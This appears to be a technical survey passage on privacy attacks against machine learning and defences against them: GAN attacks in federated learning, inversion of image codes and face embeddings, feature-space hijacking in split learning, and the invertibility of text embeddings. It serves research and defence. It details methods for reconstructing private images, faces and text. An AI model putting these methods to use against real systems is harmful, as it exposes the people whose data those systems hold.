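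For stricter budgets, Hitaj and colleagues rely on the argument that the attack exploits what many records have in common, not the effect of any single one. Suppose a victim contributes ten photographs and the attack produces a recognizable face with probability 0.90. If the victim left out one photograph, the probability might fall to 0.88, a ratio of 1.02, which is well within the factor of 2.7 that a record-level ε of 1 permits. For all ten photographs together, the permitted factor is about 22,000, so the probability could be as low as 0.00004 if the victim had not taken part. The attacker can therefore learn what the victim looks like while the guarantee still holds.

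By the same arithmetic, a strict record-level guarantee does protect someone who contributes only a few records. With a record-level ε of 0.1, the total for ten photographs would be 1, so the attack could succeed with a probability of 0.90 only if it would have succeeded at least a third of the time without the victim's photographs. But the guarantee also limits how well the model can learn that person's face, which supports Hitaj and colleagues' broader claim that the attack works for as long as the model is learning. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey, reaches the same conclusion about record-level budgets.

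### How much noise it takes

Huang and colleagues added noise to each participant's whole update, in runs on MNIST with ten participants. At a stated ε of 0.1, the attack still produced recognizable digits and the classifier lost little accuracy. At 0.004, the digits were unrecognizable, but accuracy fell from about 99.2% without a defence to 91.65%. These values of ε are hard to interpret, but the 0.1 probably covers something narrower than the whole of training, such as a single round. If it covered all of training, it would be an extremely strong guarantee, and a model with ten participants could hardly have remained so accurate.

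Their other tests state the strength of each defence directly, which avoids this problem. The noise was Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Clipping capped the values in an update, and sparsification removed a given percentage of them. For each defence, the table shows the strongest setting at which the attack still worked and the weakest at which it failed, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets.

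| Defence | Attack still worked | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.1 (96.7%) | σ = 0.2 (93.8%) |
| Clipping | Bound of 0.5 (98.4%) | Bound of 0.1 (97%) |
| Sparsification | 90% removed (99.0%) | No setting tested |

Clipping stopped the attack with less loss of accuracy than noise did, perhaps because it limits how much the adversary's false labels can change the shared model. It also takes little compute, so it deserves further testing. Huang and colleagues didn't test it against an adversary who knew about the clipping and adjusted its updates to get around it.

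In *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, Gilbert (2022) found that much less noise was enough to stop the generator from producing anything resembling the training images. The experiment altered each of the discriminator's weights by at most 0.01. However, Gilbert trained the GAN directly on CIFAR-10 for five epochs, without federated learning, and the attack does poorly on CIFAR-10 anyway. In the proposed defence, each client also adds its own noise, most of which cancels out when the server averages the models. With 100 clients, the typical noise in the average is a tenth of what each client added. An adversarial participant sees only this average, so it would face far less noise than the generator in the experiment. Gilbert acknowledges that the method protects clients' local models but gives no guarantee for the shared one.

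### Sharing less and hiding individual updates

Uploading fewer parameters offers little protection. The 2017 attack still worked on MNIST when participants shared only 10% of their parameters, and Huang and colleagues similarly found that sparsification that removed 90% of each update had almost no effect on the attack. The adversary doesn't need to see any particular parameter change as long as the model is accurate, and participants who share only a tenth of their changes can still build an accurate model over many rounds.

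Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server compute the average of many updates without seeing any individual update. Hitaj and colleagues argued that it would not stop their attack, but did not run the experiment. Their reasoning is strong, because the adversary works from the shared model, which every participant still receives under secure aggregation. Huang and colleagues made the same argument and extended it to homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data. Their experiments come close to a direct test of secure aggregation, because the adversary used only the averaged model, which is all that a participant would receive.

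The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* nevertheless recommends cryptographic protocols to hamper the generator. This makes sense for mGAN-AI, which depends on individual updates. Against a malicious participant, encryption could even be counterproductive, because the server couldn't inspect individual updates for anything suspicious.

Secure aggregation has limits against a malicious server. Gilbert argues that the server could enrol large numbers of fake clients and use them to unmask a real client's model. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes an attack in which the server manipulates the model's parameters to recover clients' inputs exactly. According to the paper, secure aggregation might prevent the server from telling whose data it had recovered, but would not prevent the recovery given enough rounds. The only robust defence it identifies is local differential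 privacy, in which each client adds enough noise to protect its data before sending anything.

### User-level differential privacy

Hitaj and colleagues expected that differential privacy at the level of a user or device would protect against their attack, but did not know how to build a practical system with it. Later in 2017, *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, by Geyer, Klein and Nabi, showed that an algorithm could hide a client's entire contribution with only a minor loss in performance if enough clients took part. They did not test the algorithm against the GAN attack, and no such test seems to have appeared in the nine years since.

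The definition of user-level differential privacy gives good reason to expect protection. Suppose only the victim has photographs of their face, and without them the attack would produce a recognizable likeness with probability 0.001. Under a user-level ε of 1, including the photographs can raise that probability to at most 0.0027.

But the same limit applies to the shared model's ability to recognize the victim. Adding the victim's photographs can almost never teach the model a face it would almost never have learned without them. User-level privacy therefore suits classes that many people contribute to, such as handwritten digits, where the model can learn what a 3 looks like without depending on any one person. It doesn't work for a system in which every class is one person, which is where the GAN attack does most harm. The designers of such a system would have to give up either the privacy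 guarantee or the shared classifier.

### Defences that change the training data

A participant can train on altered data instead of adding noise to the updates. *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhang and Luo, 2020) proposes one such defence, Anti-GAN. The defender trains a GAN on their own private images and uses it to produce scrambled versions that remain useful for classification.

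Two objectives pull the defender's generator in different directions. One divides each generated image into small windows and pushes the variance of the pixels in each window towards a chosen value, which disrupts edges and flat areas. The other preserves information that a classifier can use. The discriminator never compares images directly, but only the features that the first layer of a pretrained network extracts from them. The defender then mixes each real image *x* with a generated image *x′* of the same class:

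$$\hat{x}=\mu x+(1-\mu)x'$$

Only the mixtures enter the shared training. A larger μ retains more of the real image, which improves accuracy but weakens privacy.

On MNIST with μ = 0.5, Anti-GAN reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5% relative to training on real images. The drop was 22.4% without the mixing step and 11% without the feature extractor. Without the scrambling objective it was only 4.1%, but the attacker recovered clear digits. Even with all three components, the attacker could still recover some recognizable digits at other settings. The attacker recovered almost nothing recognizable from CIFAR-10, but the ordinary attack also fails there, so this is weak evidence for the defence.

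Zhang and Luo didn't run the 2017 attack because they found that it needed careful tuning and timing. They used a stronger substitute that trained a GAN directly on the defender's data instead of learning through the shared model. Direct access to the data makes the test harder for the defence in one respect, but the substitute included no step to undo the mixing. The defence depends on keeping *x′* and μ secret and using each real image only once. An adaptive attacker might try to separate the two components, and Anti-GAN has no formal guarantee that this would fail.

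In *Differentially Private Data Generative Models* (2018), each participant trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) under differential privacy, a formal guarantee, with ε = 1, and uses it to generate data for the shared model. The paper reports that this mitigates the GAN attack and keeps accuracy high on four datasets. The method requires public data, which made up half of each participant's data in the experiments.

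### Combining models without averaging them

Huang and colleagues proposed a defence that leaves participants' data and training unchanged. In their method, Fed-EDKD, the server keeps the *K* local models separate and averages their outputs for each input *x*:

$$M_T(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}M^k(x)$$

Sending all *K* models to every participant would require a lot of communication and would expose each local model, so the server trains a single "student" model to imitate their combined output. Because the server has no real images for this training, it trains a generator to produce inputs that the combined models classify confidently, with roughly equal numbers in each class. These inputs need not look like real images. The student becomes the shared model for the next round.

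The attack then produced mostly blurred digits, and faces with almost no recognizable features. The structural similarity between generated and real images, which equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.49 with ordinary averaging to 0.04. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.5% when participants had similar data. The drop was larger, from 97.9% to 94.7%, when each participant held only two digits.

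The researchers say the method works because it limits the adversary's direct influence to 1/*K* of the weights in the combined model. This explanation seems incomplete, because ordinary averaging also shrinks the adversary's changes to 1/*K* of their size. The student's training may matter as much, because the student learns from artificial inputs and so may never acquire the fine visual detail that the attacker's generator would exploit.

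Fed-EDKD takes the server about 65 seconds of computing time per round, compared with a thousandth of a second for averaging. The server must also run each local model separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation and gives a dishonest server the individual updates that mGAN-AI requires. Fed-EDKD therefore makes sense only where participants trust the server more than they trust one another.

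### Recent tests

Researchers have run few new tests of the GAN attack in 2025 and 2026. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports one that measured the damage to eight types of classifier. Without outlier detection, a sustained attack reduced a CNN's accuracy from 94.5% to 91.7% and a random forest's from 77.7% to 55.1%. The accuracy of some other classifiers barely changed, so a server that monitors only for falling accuracy could easily miss the attack. These figures don't measure how much the generated images revealed.

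Much recent work concerns gradient inversion, in which an attacker searches for inputs that would have produced an observed update. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes how a server can reconstruct clients' data this way, by observing updates or by manipulating the model. Participants may be able to do this too. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), a malicious client combines gradient inversion with manipulated updates to reconstruct other clients' data. The paper reports that standard defences can fail against this attack and sometimes increase the leakage. A project that has blocked the 2017 attack, for example by clipping updates, can't assume it is safe from other participants.

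## Recovering images from latent codes

Gradient inversion works from model updates, which usually combine the effects of many images. A latent code gives an attacker a more direct route to the original image, because the encoder computed it from that image alone. Servers receive these codes throughout split learning and also in split inference, where a device runs the first layers of a trained model on each new input and a server runs the rest. Face recognition systems typically store an embedding of every enrolled person.

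What an attacker can do with a code depends on whether they can query the encoder, see its parameters or control its training.

### Training a decoder on paired data

An attacker who can query the encoder φ can train an inverter, which researchers who work on images usually call a decoder. The attacker runs public images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ through the encoder to collect paired data, then trains the decoder *g* to minimize

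$$L_g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|g(\varphi(x_i))-x_i\big\|^2$$

After training, the attacker feeds the victim's code into the decoder, which outputs an image. The attacker needs no queries if they can obtain enough images paired with their codes.

A decoder trained with squared error blurs any detail the code doesn't determine, because the guess with the lowest expected error is the average of all the images that fit the code. If a code fits a face with glasses and the same face without glasses equally well, the decoder will draw half-transparent glasses.

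Li, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *PrivyNet*, used decoders to find out how an encoder's design affects leakage. They scored reconstructions by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{range of pixel values}}{\text{root-mean-square error}}$$

At 20 decibels, the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the range from black to white, and at 10 decibels by about a third.

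Their encoder consisted of the first few layers of the image classifier VGG-16, and the images came from CIFAR-10. Each layer outputs channels, which are grids that each record where a particular pattern appears in the image. Adding layers or removing channels lowered the PSNR of the reconstructions. A single layer with four channels was enough to keep the PSNR at or below 28 decibels (a typical error of 4%). The researchers chose six layers with four channels for a limit of 17 decibels (14%). But classifiers were much less accurate on codes that combined many layers with few channels.

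With four layers, the most useful single channel gave a classifier about four times the accuracy of the least useful one, and PSNR varied by about 6 decibels between channels. A channel's usefulness was almost uncorrelated with its leakage, so a designer can drop channels that reveal a lot and contribute little. In a test with six layers and eight channels, dropping such channels before choosing at random from the rest improved average accuracy by 1.1% and lowered PSNR by 1.25 decibels.

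These figures show how much one type of decoder recovered, which may be less than the code contains.

### Sharing features or only a summary of them

A data owner could also share a statistical summary of many codes instead of the codes themselves. In *Parametric Feature Transfer*, Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in federated learning where each client communicates only once. Every client runs its images through a public encoder to get feature vectors. In their method, FedPFT, the client then fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of bell-shaped distributions, to each class's features and sends only the distributions' centres, spreads and weights. The server draws artificial features from the mixtures and trains a classifier on them.

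The researchers trained a diffusion model as the decoder to attack both schemes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. This one also received a feature vector at every step. Such a decoder produces a sharp image where one trained to minimise squared error would produce a blurred average, although the details it fills in may be wrong.

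The attacker could query the encoder and had all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while the victim held the 10,000 test images. This assumption is generous to the attacker because both sets come from the same source. The researchers removed the 1,000 test images that most resembled a training image. The table includes a no-attack baseline that takes the closest training image.

| Attacker's material | Images scored | PSNR | Structural similarity |
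|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features, ResNet-50 encoder | All | 13.5 | 0.168 |
| Raw features, ResNet-50 encoder | Best 1% | 16.5 | 0.535 |
| Raw features, masked autoencoder | All | 15.6 | 0.276 |
| Raw features, masked autoencoder | Best 1% | 19.5 | 0.674 |
| Summaries, ResNet-50 encoder | Best 1% | 14.7 | 0.508 |
| Closest training image | Best 1% | 14.7 | 0.500 |

The researchers picked the best 1% by comparing reconstructions with the originals, which a real attacker could not do. An attacker can still guess which reconstructions to trust by generating ten from each feature vector and keeping the sets in which all ten are similar. The top 1% selected this way reached 14.7 decibels with ResNet-50 and 17.9 with the masked autoencoder, an encoder that learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

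Raw features leaked information about individual images, and the amount depended heavily on the encoder. The average reconstruction from ResNet-50 features was rough, with a typical pixel error of about a fifth of the range. The summaries gave the attacker almost nothing beyond what the training images already provided. They also reduced accuracy only slightly. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, a classifier scored 95.4% with raw features and 94.8% with the largest mixtures, but 86.4% with a differentially private version.

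Averaging feature vectors offers less protection when a client has few images of a class. If a client has only one photograph of a person, the average it sends is that photograph's feature vector.

### Searching for an image that has the right code

An attacker who has the encoder's parameters can search for the image directly. The simplest search starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent to minimize

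$$L(x)=d(\varphi(x),e)+\lambda R(x)$$

where *e* is the victim's code, *d* is the distance between two codes, and *R* penalizes implausible images. An early version used total variation for *R*, which does nothing to favour a face over a smooth blur.

A generator trained on public images captures far more of what makes an image plausible. The attacker keeps the generator *G* fixed and searches over its input *z*:

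$$\hat z=\arg\min_z\; d(\varphi(G(z)),e)$$

The reconstruction is $G(\hat z)$. Because the generator mostly produces images like its training images, the search is much less likely to return a meaningless pattern that happens to have the right code.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, measured how much the generator adds. Their attack, generative model inversion, is the one that Xie and colleagues describe as using a generator after training has ended. It starts from a class label and the classifier's parameters, without the latent code of any photograph, so the result is a class representative. The search minimizes

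$$-D(G(z))-\lambda\log p_\theta(a\mid G(z))$$

The first term is low when the discriminator *D*, which the attacker trained along with the generator, scores the image as realistic. The second is low when the target classifier assigns the image to person *a*. The researchers set λ to 100, ran the search from five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest second term.

The target classifiers were trained on 30,000 photographs to recognize 1,000 people, and the generator was trained on photographs of other people. A separate face classifier, which was 96% accurate on real photographs of the 1,000 people, evaluated the reconstructions to guard against images that fool only the target. The table shows how often this classifier's top prediction was the right person, and how often the right person was among its top five.

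| Search | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels and target classifier, no generator | 0%, 0% | 0%, 1% | 0%, 1% |
| Generator, no target classifier | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Generator and target classifier | 28%, 53% | 44%, 72% | 46%, 76% |

The pixel search found images that the target assigned to the right person, but they looked like noise. The generator alone produced realistic faces of the wrong people. Combining the two worked because the generator supplied the general structure of a face and the classifier supplied the identity.

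The public images don't have to match the private ones closely. Zhang and colleagues varied the public images in tests where the attacker apparently also had the victim's photograph with the centre of the face hidden, which makes the task easier. Cutting the number of people in the public set from 1,000 to 100 lowered the success rate by at most 7 percentage points. Switching to a different collection, where many more people wore sunglasses, lowered it from about 80% to about 50%. Aligning and cropping the faces raised it to between 66% and 70%.

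### Diffusion models in place of GANs

Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, replaced the GAN in the search with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator. They attacked split inference, and assumed that the server knows the encoder's parameters. This is increasingly realistic, because many systems use a public encoder without changing it. The attack repeats the following steps until no noise is left:

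1. Start from random noise, or from the result of the previous round.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image behind the current noisy one.
3. Run the estimate through the encoder and measure its distance from the victim's code.
4. Remove a little noise, in a direction that reduces this distance.

If $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ is the noise that the diffusion model detects in it, and $\alpha_t$ rises towards 1 as the image becomes cleaner, the estimate and the loss are

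$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad L=d(\varphi(\hat x_0),e)$$

The attack compares codes using its estimate of the clean image because encoders are trained on clean images and give unreliable codes for noisy ones. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, so the attacker converts the estimate to pixels before each comparison. An enhanced version starts from the rough output of a trained decoder.

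The targets included CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used public encoders, with splits as deep as the twelfth layer. Lei and colleagues report much better reconstructions from deep layers than earlier searches achieved. The test used only 30 photographs, but it gave the strongest earlier method, GLASS, the advantage of one GAN for faces and another for other images. The diffusion attack used a single general model, so the attacker didn't have to know what kind of photograph to expect. The results also weaken the case for relying on depth as a defence, because a deep layer may stop a simple decoder from recovering the image but still leave enough information for a search that uses a good model of natural images.

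GANs are also still used. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) proposes a new GAN-based attack on the same kind of system.

### Faces from embeddings

Face embeddings present a different problem from intermediate codes. A recognition system works best if photographs of the same person have similar embeddings, so training encourages the encoder to discard details such as pose and lighting. An attacker may therefore be able to recover what someone looks like without recovering the original photograph.

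*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) reviews the development of these attacks. NbNet, from 2018, was one of the first to invert an embedding from a deep face recognition model. In 2023, ID3PM used the target embedding to steer a diffusion model. Arc2Face, from 2024, learned from millions of web images to generate a person's face directly from an embedding. Another method trains a small network, called an adapter, to convert embeddings from an unfamiliar recognition model into a form that a general face generator can use. According to the paper, the latest GAN and diffusion attacks produce photorealistic faces that reliably pass face verification. An attacker could use such an image to impersonate the person it depicts, even if it differs from every photograph of them.

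Some attacks work without access to the embedding. If a system returns a similarity score between a submitted photograph and an enrolled person, an attacker can keep altering an image to raise the score. Hiding the embeddings therefore doesn't prevent inversion if outsiders can query the scores.

*DiffMI* (2025) avoids the need to train for each target recognition system by searching the inputs of an existing diffusion model. In white-box and black-box tests, it compromised a range of systems, including some designed to resist inversion, and performed nearly as well as attacks that require training. Later work includes *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) and *LBFTI* (2026), which is designed to restore fine facial detail while preserving identity.

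The *DiffMI* paper suggests that a system that matches identities very well may be inherently vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues proved a related result for classifiers. The more a model's predictions depend on sensitive features, the more closely an ideal attacker can infer those features from it. Both arguments suggest that better recognition will tend to increase leakage, though neither rules out defences that restrict access to the embeddings or scores.

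### Hijacking the encoder during training

In split learning, the server receives codes from a client's encoder. It can neither inspect nor query that encoder, as it would normally need to do to train a decoder or search for a matching image. But the server also sends the client the gradients that train the encoder. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed that a malicious server can use these gradients to make the encoder produce codes that the server already knows how to decode, which the paper calls the feature-space hijacking attack.

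The server needs public images of the same general kind as the client's, such as faces if the client trains on faces. It doesn't need to know the encoder's architecture or parameters, or even what task the client wants to learn. It trains three networks of its own: a pilot encoder $\tilde\varphi$, a decoder *g* and a discriminator *D*. Each iteration of the setup phase goes as follows:

1. The client runs a batch of private images through its encoder φ and sends the codes to the server.
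2. The server trains the pilot encoder and the decoder together on public images, so that the decoder can reproduce an image from its pilot code.
3. The server trains the discriminator to distinguish pilot codes from the client's codes.
4. The server sends back a gradient that trains the client's encoder to fool the discriminator.

The three losses are

$$L_{\tilde\varphi,g}=\big\|g(\tilde\varphi(x_{\text{pub}}))-x_{\text{pub}}\big\|^2$$

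$$L_D=\log\big(1-D(\tilde\varphi(x_{\text{pub}}))\big)+\log D(\varphi(x_{\text{priv}}))$$

$$L_\varphi=\log\big(1-D(\varphi(x_{\text{priv}}))\big)$$

where *D* outputs the probability that a code came from the pilot encoder. In the experiments, the researchers used a variant of the adversarial losses that made training more stable. The client follows the protocol throughout, but the gradient it receives has nothing to do with its chosen task.

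In the inference phase, the server runs the client's codes through its own decoder to obtain $g(\varphi(x_{\text{priv}}))$, an approximation of each private image. Unlike the 2017 GAN attack, this attack recovers individual records, and the server can link each one to the client that sent it.

The discriminator only makes the client's codes look like pilot codes as a group. Its loss doesn't require the code of a particular 3 to match the pilot code of the same 3, so the encoder could in principle learn to give every 3 the code of an 8. This rarely happened in the experiments, perhaps because both encoders are convolutional networks, which tend to preserve the layout of an image.

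Pasquini and colleagues accurately reconstructed handwritten digits and clothing within 1,000 iterations. Characters from many alphabets took about 2,000, and faces from the CelebA collection about 3,000. In *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking*, Mao, Xin and colleagues (2023) later measured a mean squared error of 0.021 on handwritten digits. If their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, as in the original experiments, the typical pixel was off by about 7% of the range.

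Pasquini and colleagues split the client's network at four depths and found that depth offered almost no protection. Deeper splits slowed the attack without noticeably raising its final error. In *PrivyNet*, extra layers discarded detail because nobody had trained them to preserve it, whereas a hijacked encoder is trained to preserve whatever the server's decoder needs.

The attack also tolerated large differences between public and private images:

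- **Faces:** Attacking CelebA with a more varied face collection, UTKFace, gave almost the same error as using public images from CelebA itself. In the reverse direction, the attack recovered infants and greyscale pictures, neither of which CelebA contains.
- **Digits:** When the researchers removed one digit from the public set, the error for that digit was usually only slightly higher than for the others. Zero was the exception, though even its reconstructions were recognizable.
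- **Objects:** The public set covered 10 types of object and the private set 200, so the attacker had never seen about 95% of the private classes. The reconstructions had altered colours and missing details but still resembled the originals.

An attacker who wants only one attribute can replace the decoder with a classifier. This attack identified gender in face images with over 90% accuracy and matched each image to the correct person out of 40.

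The researchers concluded that the attack would be difficult to detect. A client would struggle to notice it by checking the model's progress, because the client holds only part of the network and relies on the server to report accuracy. Even if the client calculates the loss itself, the server can train a second network to supply convincing outputs. Mao and colleagues note that others have since designed two methods for clients to detect hijacking.

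### Keeping the encoder secret

Li and colleagues assumed that attackers would have pairs of images and codes but would not know the encoder. Keeping the encoder secret is meant to prevent searches, which need its parameters, but it does not protect against an attacker who trains a decoder on the pairs. Li and colleagues took their encoder from a public network, so they proposed to disguise it by drawing on a pool of such networks and keeping the choice of channels secret.

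An attacker with one known image and its code could identify the eight released channels of VGG-16's sixth layer without trying all of the roughly 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight channels from 128. They could calculate all 128 channels for the image and compare each released channel with them, which takes at most 1,024 comparisons. Li and colleagues also proposed removing channels from earlier layers, which would make these matches inexact. They found that removing half the channels from those layers barely affected accuracy or leakage. They argued that the resulting network would be secret, but didn't test this by attacking it.

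### Adding adversarial noise to the codes

Random noise disturbs every part of a code equally, including parts that matter little to a decoder. Chen, Qiang and Ruan (2022), in *Adversarial Representation Sharing*, designed noise to do as much damage as possible to reconstruction. Each participant trains a substitute decoder *g* to imitate the attacker's, then changes the code *e* in *n* small steps that increase the decoder's error:

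$$e\leftarrow e+\frac{\epsilon}{n}\,\text{sign}\big(m\cdot\nabla_e\|x-g(e)\|\big)$$

The noise changes each number in the code by at most ε in total. (This ε is not a privacy budget.) The mask *m* is a secret list of zeros and ones that determines which parts of the code a participant alters.

With ε = 50, reconstructions of CelebA faces had a PSNR of 9.9 decibels, compared with 15.5 for random noise of the same strength. These values correspond to typical pixel errors of 32% and 17% of the range. A classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from the codes fell from 93.7% to 88.3%. The defence did worse on structural similarity, where lower is better, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.30 and 0.25 for two competing defences, so its ranking depends on the measure.

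The masks are meant to stop an adaptive attacker, who could add the same kind of noise to their own codes and train a new decoder on them. Without masks, the reconstructed faces were blurry but kept some identifying features. Chen and colleagues argue that nobody could guess a long mask by brute force. But an attacker may not have to guess it, because they could train a single decoder on codes with many different random masks, or learn a victim's mask from any public photographs of the victim.

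### Protecting split learning

One early defence, NoPeek, adds a penalty to the client's training for distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence between the images and their codes. The client minimizes

$$\alpha_1\,\text{DCOR}(x,\varphi(x))+\alpha_2\,L_{\text{task}}$$

where a larger $\alpha_1$ puts more weight on privacy. Pasquini and colleagues found that the penalty stopped hijacking only when $\alpha_1$ was so large that the encoder could no longer learn anything useful. A malicious server could overcome even that by multiplying its own loss by 25. They also trained an encoder whose codes had minimal distance correlation with the images but still allowed accurate reconstruction, so a low value doesn't show that a code is safe. Lei and colleagues recovered images despite NoPeek in split inference, where the server cannot influence training.

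Mao and colleagues propose a defence that changes the codes themselves. The client keeps only the largest values in each code, caps them, sets some to zero at random and adds noise to the rest. The researchers derived a differential privacy guarantee for this procedure. In tests on handwritten digits with a privacy budget of ε = 4, the error of the hijacking attack rose from 0.021 to 1.92. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a plain grey image would have an error of at most 1, so the attack had failed completely. The model's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, it fell from 76.2% to 74.4%. Stricter budgets reduced accuracy much more, to 76.6% on the digits with ε = 1.

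This is the most promising result against hijacking, but it needs replication. The paper's description of the attack includes a technique that Pasquini and colleagues developed for a separate attack by a malicious client, so it is unclear whether the test reproduced hijacking as they designed it.

When Zhang and colleagues applied differential privacy only to the training of digit classifiers, generative model inversion still extracted private information at ε = 0.1, and sometimes did better than at ε = 1. They explain this with the same argument that Hitaj and colleagues made about record-level noise.

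Diffusion models are also used for defence. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) uses one to obscure the codes that clients share while training a model to outline structures in medical images. To test it, the researchers saved codes from the first round of training and trained new decoders on the protected versions, which is fairer than reusing a decoder trained on unprotected codes. The attacker followed the protocol and used only that round, so the test does not cover hijacking or an attacker who adapts over many rounds.

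## Why a text embedding still contains its text

A reconstructed photograph can be slightly wrong in every pixel and still be useful to an attacker. Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, so each recovered token is either right or wrong, and an exact copy is a realistic goal. Recovering exact text from an embedding may seem surprising, since developers design embeddings to capture a passage's meaning rather than its wording.

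### Counting the bits

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it takes about 15 bits to specify one token. A passage of 32 tokens therefore needs at most

$$32\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 479\text{ bits}$$

Real passages need fewer than 479 bits because language is predictable. For example, only a few words are likely to follow "The train leaves at". An embedding of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has 12,288 bits, about 26 times that 479-bit limit.

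There are therefore far more possible vectors than passages, so an encoder could give every passage its own vector, but this isn't guaranteed. An encoder that output the length of the passage followed by 767 zeros would produce vectors of the same size and reveal almost nothing about the text.

The count also sets a ceiling. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the maximum number of tokens *L* that a vector of *d* numbers with *b* bits each can specify, for a vocabulary of size |*V*|:

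$$L\le\frac{d\times b}{\log_2|V|}$$

The 768-number embedding can give every token sequence a different vector only up to a length of 821 tokens. Beyond that, there are more sequences than vectors, so some sequences must share one.

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what any inverter can achieve. If *X* is the text, φ(*X*) its embedding and *g* the inverter, then

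$$I(X;g(\varphi(X)))\le I(X;\varphi(X))\le H(X)$$

Here *H*(*X*) is the average number of bits needed to specify the text, and *I* is the number of those bits that the embedding or the reconstruction provides. Each processing step can preserve or lose information about the text, but cannot add any. If the encoder has discarded a detail, an inverter can only guess it from general patterns in language. For example, an inverter that outputs "penicillin" after "allergic to" may have recovered the word or just picked a likely one.

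An encoder can lose information about the numbers inside it without losing any about the text. Many encoders use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so turns −1 and −2 into the same number. The Gradient argues that encoders must therefore lose some information. However, there are only finitely many passages of a given length, and two passages remain distinguishable if their vectors differ in even one number.

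### What training for search preserves

A search encoder can learn to give related passages similar vectors while still giving each passage a different one. Identical vectors would make search worse, because someone looking for a particular patient's note needs the search to distinguish it from an otherwise identical note about another patient.

Small differences in wording show up in the vectors. Vec2Text's third guess in the example about the glass artist Nabo Gass lacked only a comma. Morris and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.99 for that guess and 1.00 for the fourth, which was exactly right. They mention earlier work that found pairs of texts with similar embeddings and no words in common, but they saw no evidence that such collisions hindered their attack.

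Training for search can even make a text's wording easier to read from its embedding. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) studied DPR, a search encoder built from the language model BERT. BERT learned to fill in hidden words, and its final layers convert a latent code into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers fed DPR's embeddings into these layers without retraining.

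The table covers words that appear in both a question and the passage that answers it, excluding very common words such as "the". It shows how many of these words ranked among the 20 most probable tokens.

| Embedding | Before search training | After search training |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 16% | 63% |
| Passage | 8% | 53% |

Shared words help an encoder match questions to passages, so it makes sense that training would make them prominent. Other words ranked much lower, and sometimes an important one almost disappeared. In one case, "michael" ranked low even though it was in the passage's title. Ram and colleagues call this "token amnesia" and link it to failed searches. A low rank doesn't prove that a word is unrecoverable, since BERT's final layers were never trained to invert embeddings. The method also doesn't recover word order.

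*A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) reports the same pattern in encoders built from large language models. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the most probable tokens included "disease" and "birds".

### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only language models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, are almost always injective. These models compute a latent code, or hidden state, for each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the last token's state depends on the whole prompt.

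Let $r(s;\theta_T)$ be the last token's state for prompt *s*, where $\theta_T$ are the model's parameters after *T* training steps. With probability 1,

$$s\ne s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T)\ne r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all pairs of prompts up to the model's maximum length. The theorem assumes that:

- the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite;
- every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out ReLU, with its corner at zero, but allows GELU, a common alternative;
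- the initial parameters come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian;
- training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two different prompts and the squared distance between their states:

$$h(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

The prompts collide only where *h* is zero. Suppose a model had a single parameter θ, and the states of the two prompts were θ and θ². They would be equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and a number drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1. In general, a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that has no volume.

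Nikolaou and colleagues could rule out the first possibility by finding a single choice of parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, they choose parameters that make the final state depend on that token alone. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one part of the network to copy information about the first differing token to the final position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the exceptions for all pairs together still take up no volume. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can't map a region of parameter space that has volume to one that has none.

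The theorem treats parameters as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the network's intermediate layers but notes that the proof does not cover low-precision training or gradient clipping. Someone could also create a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same input vector.

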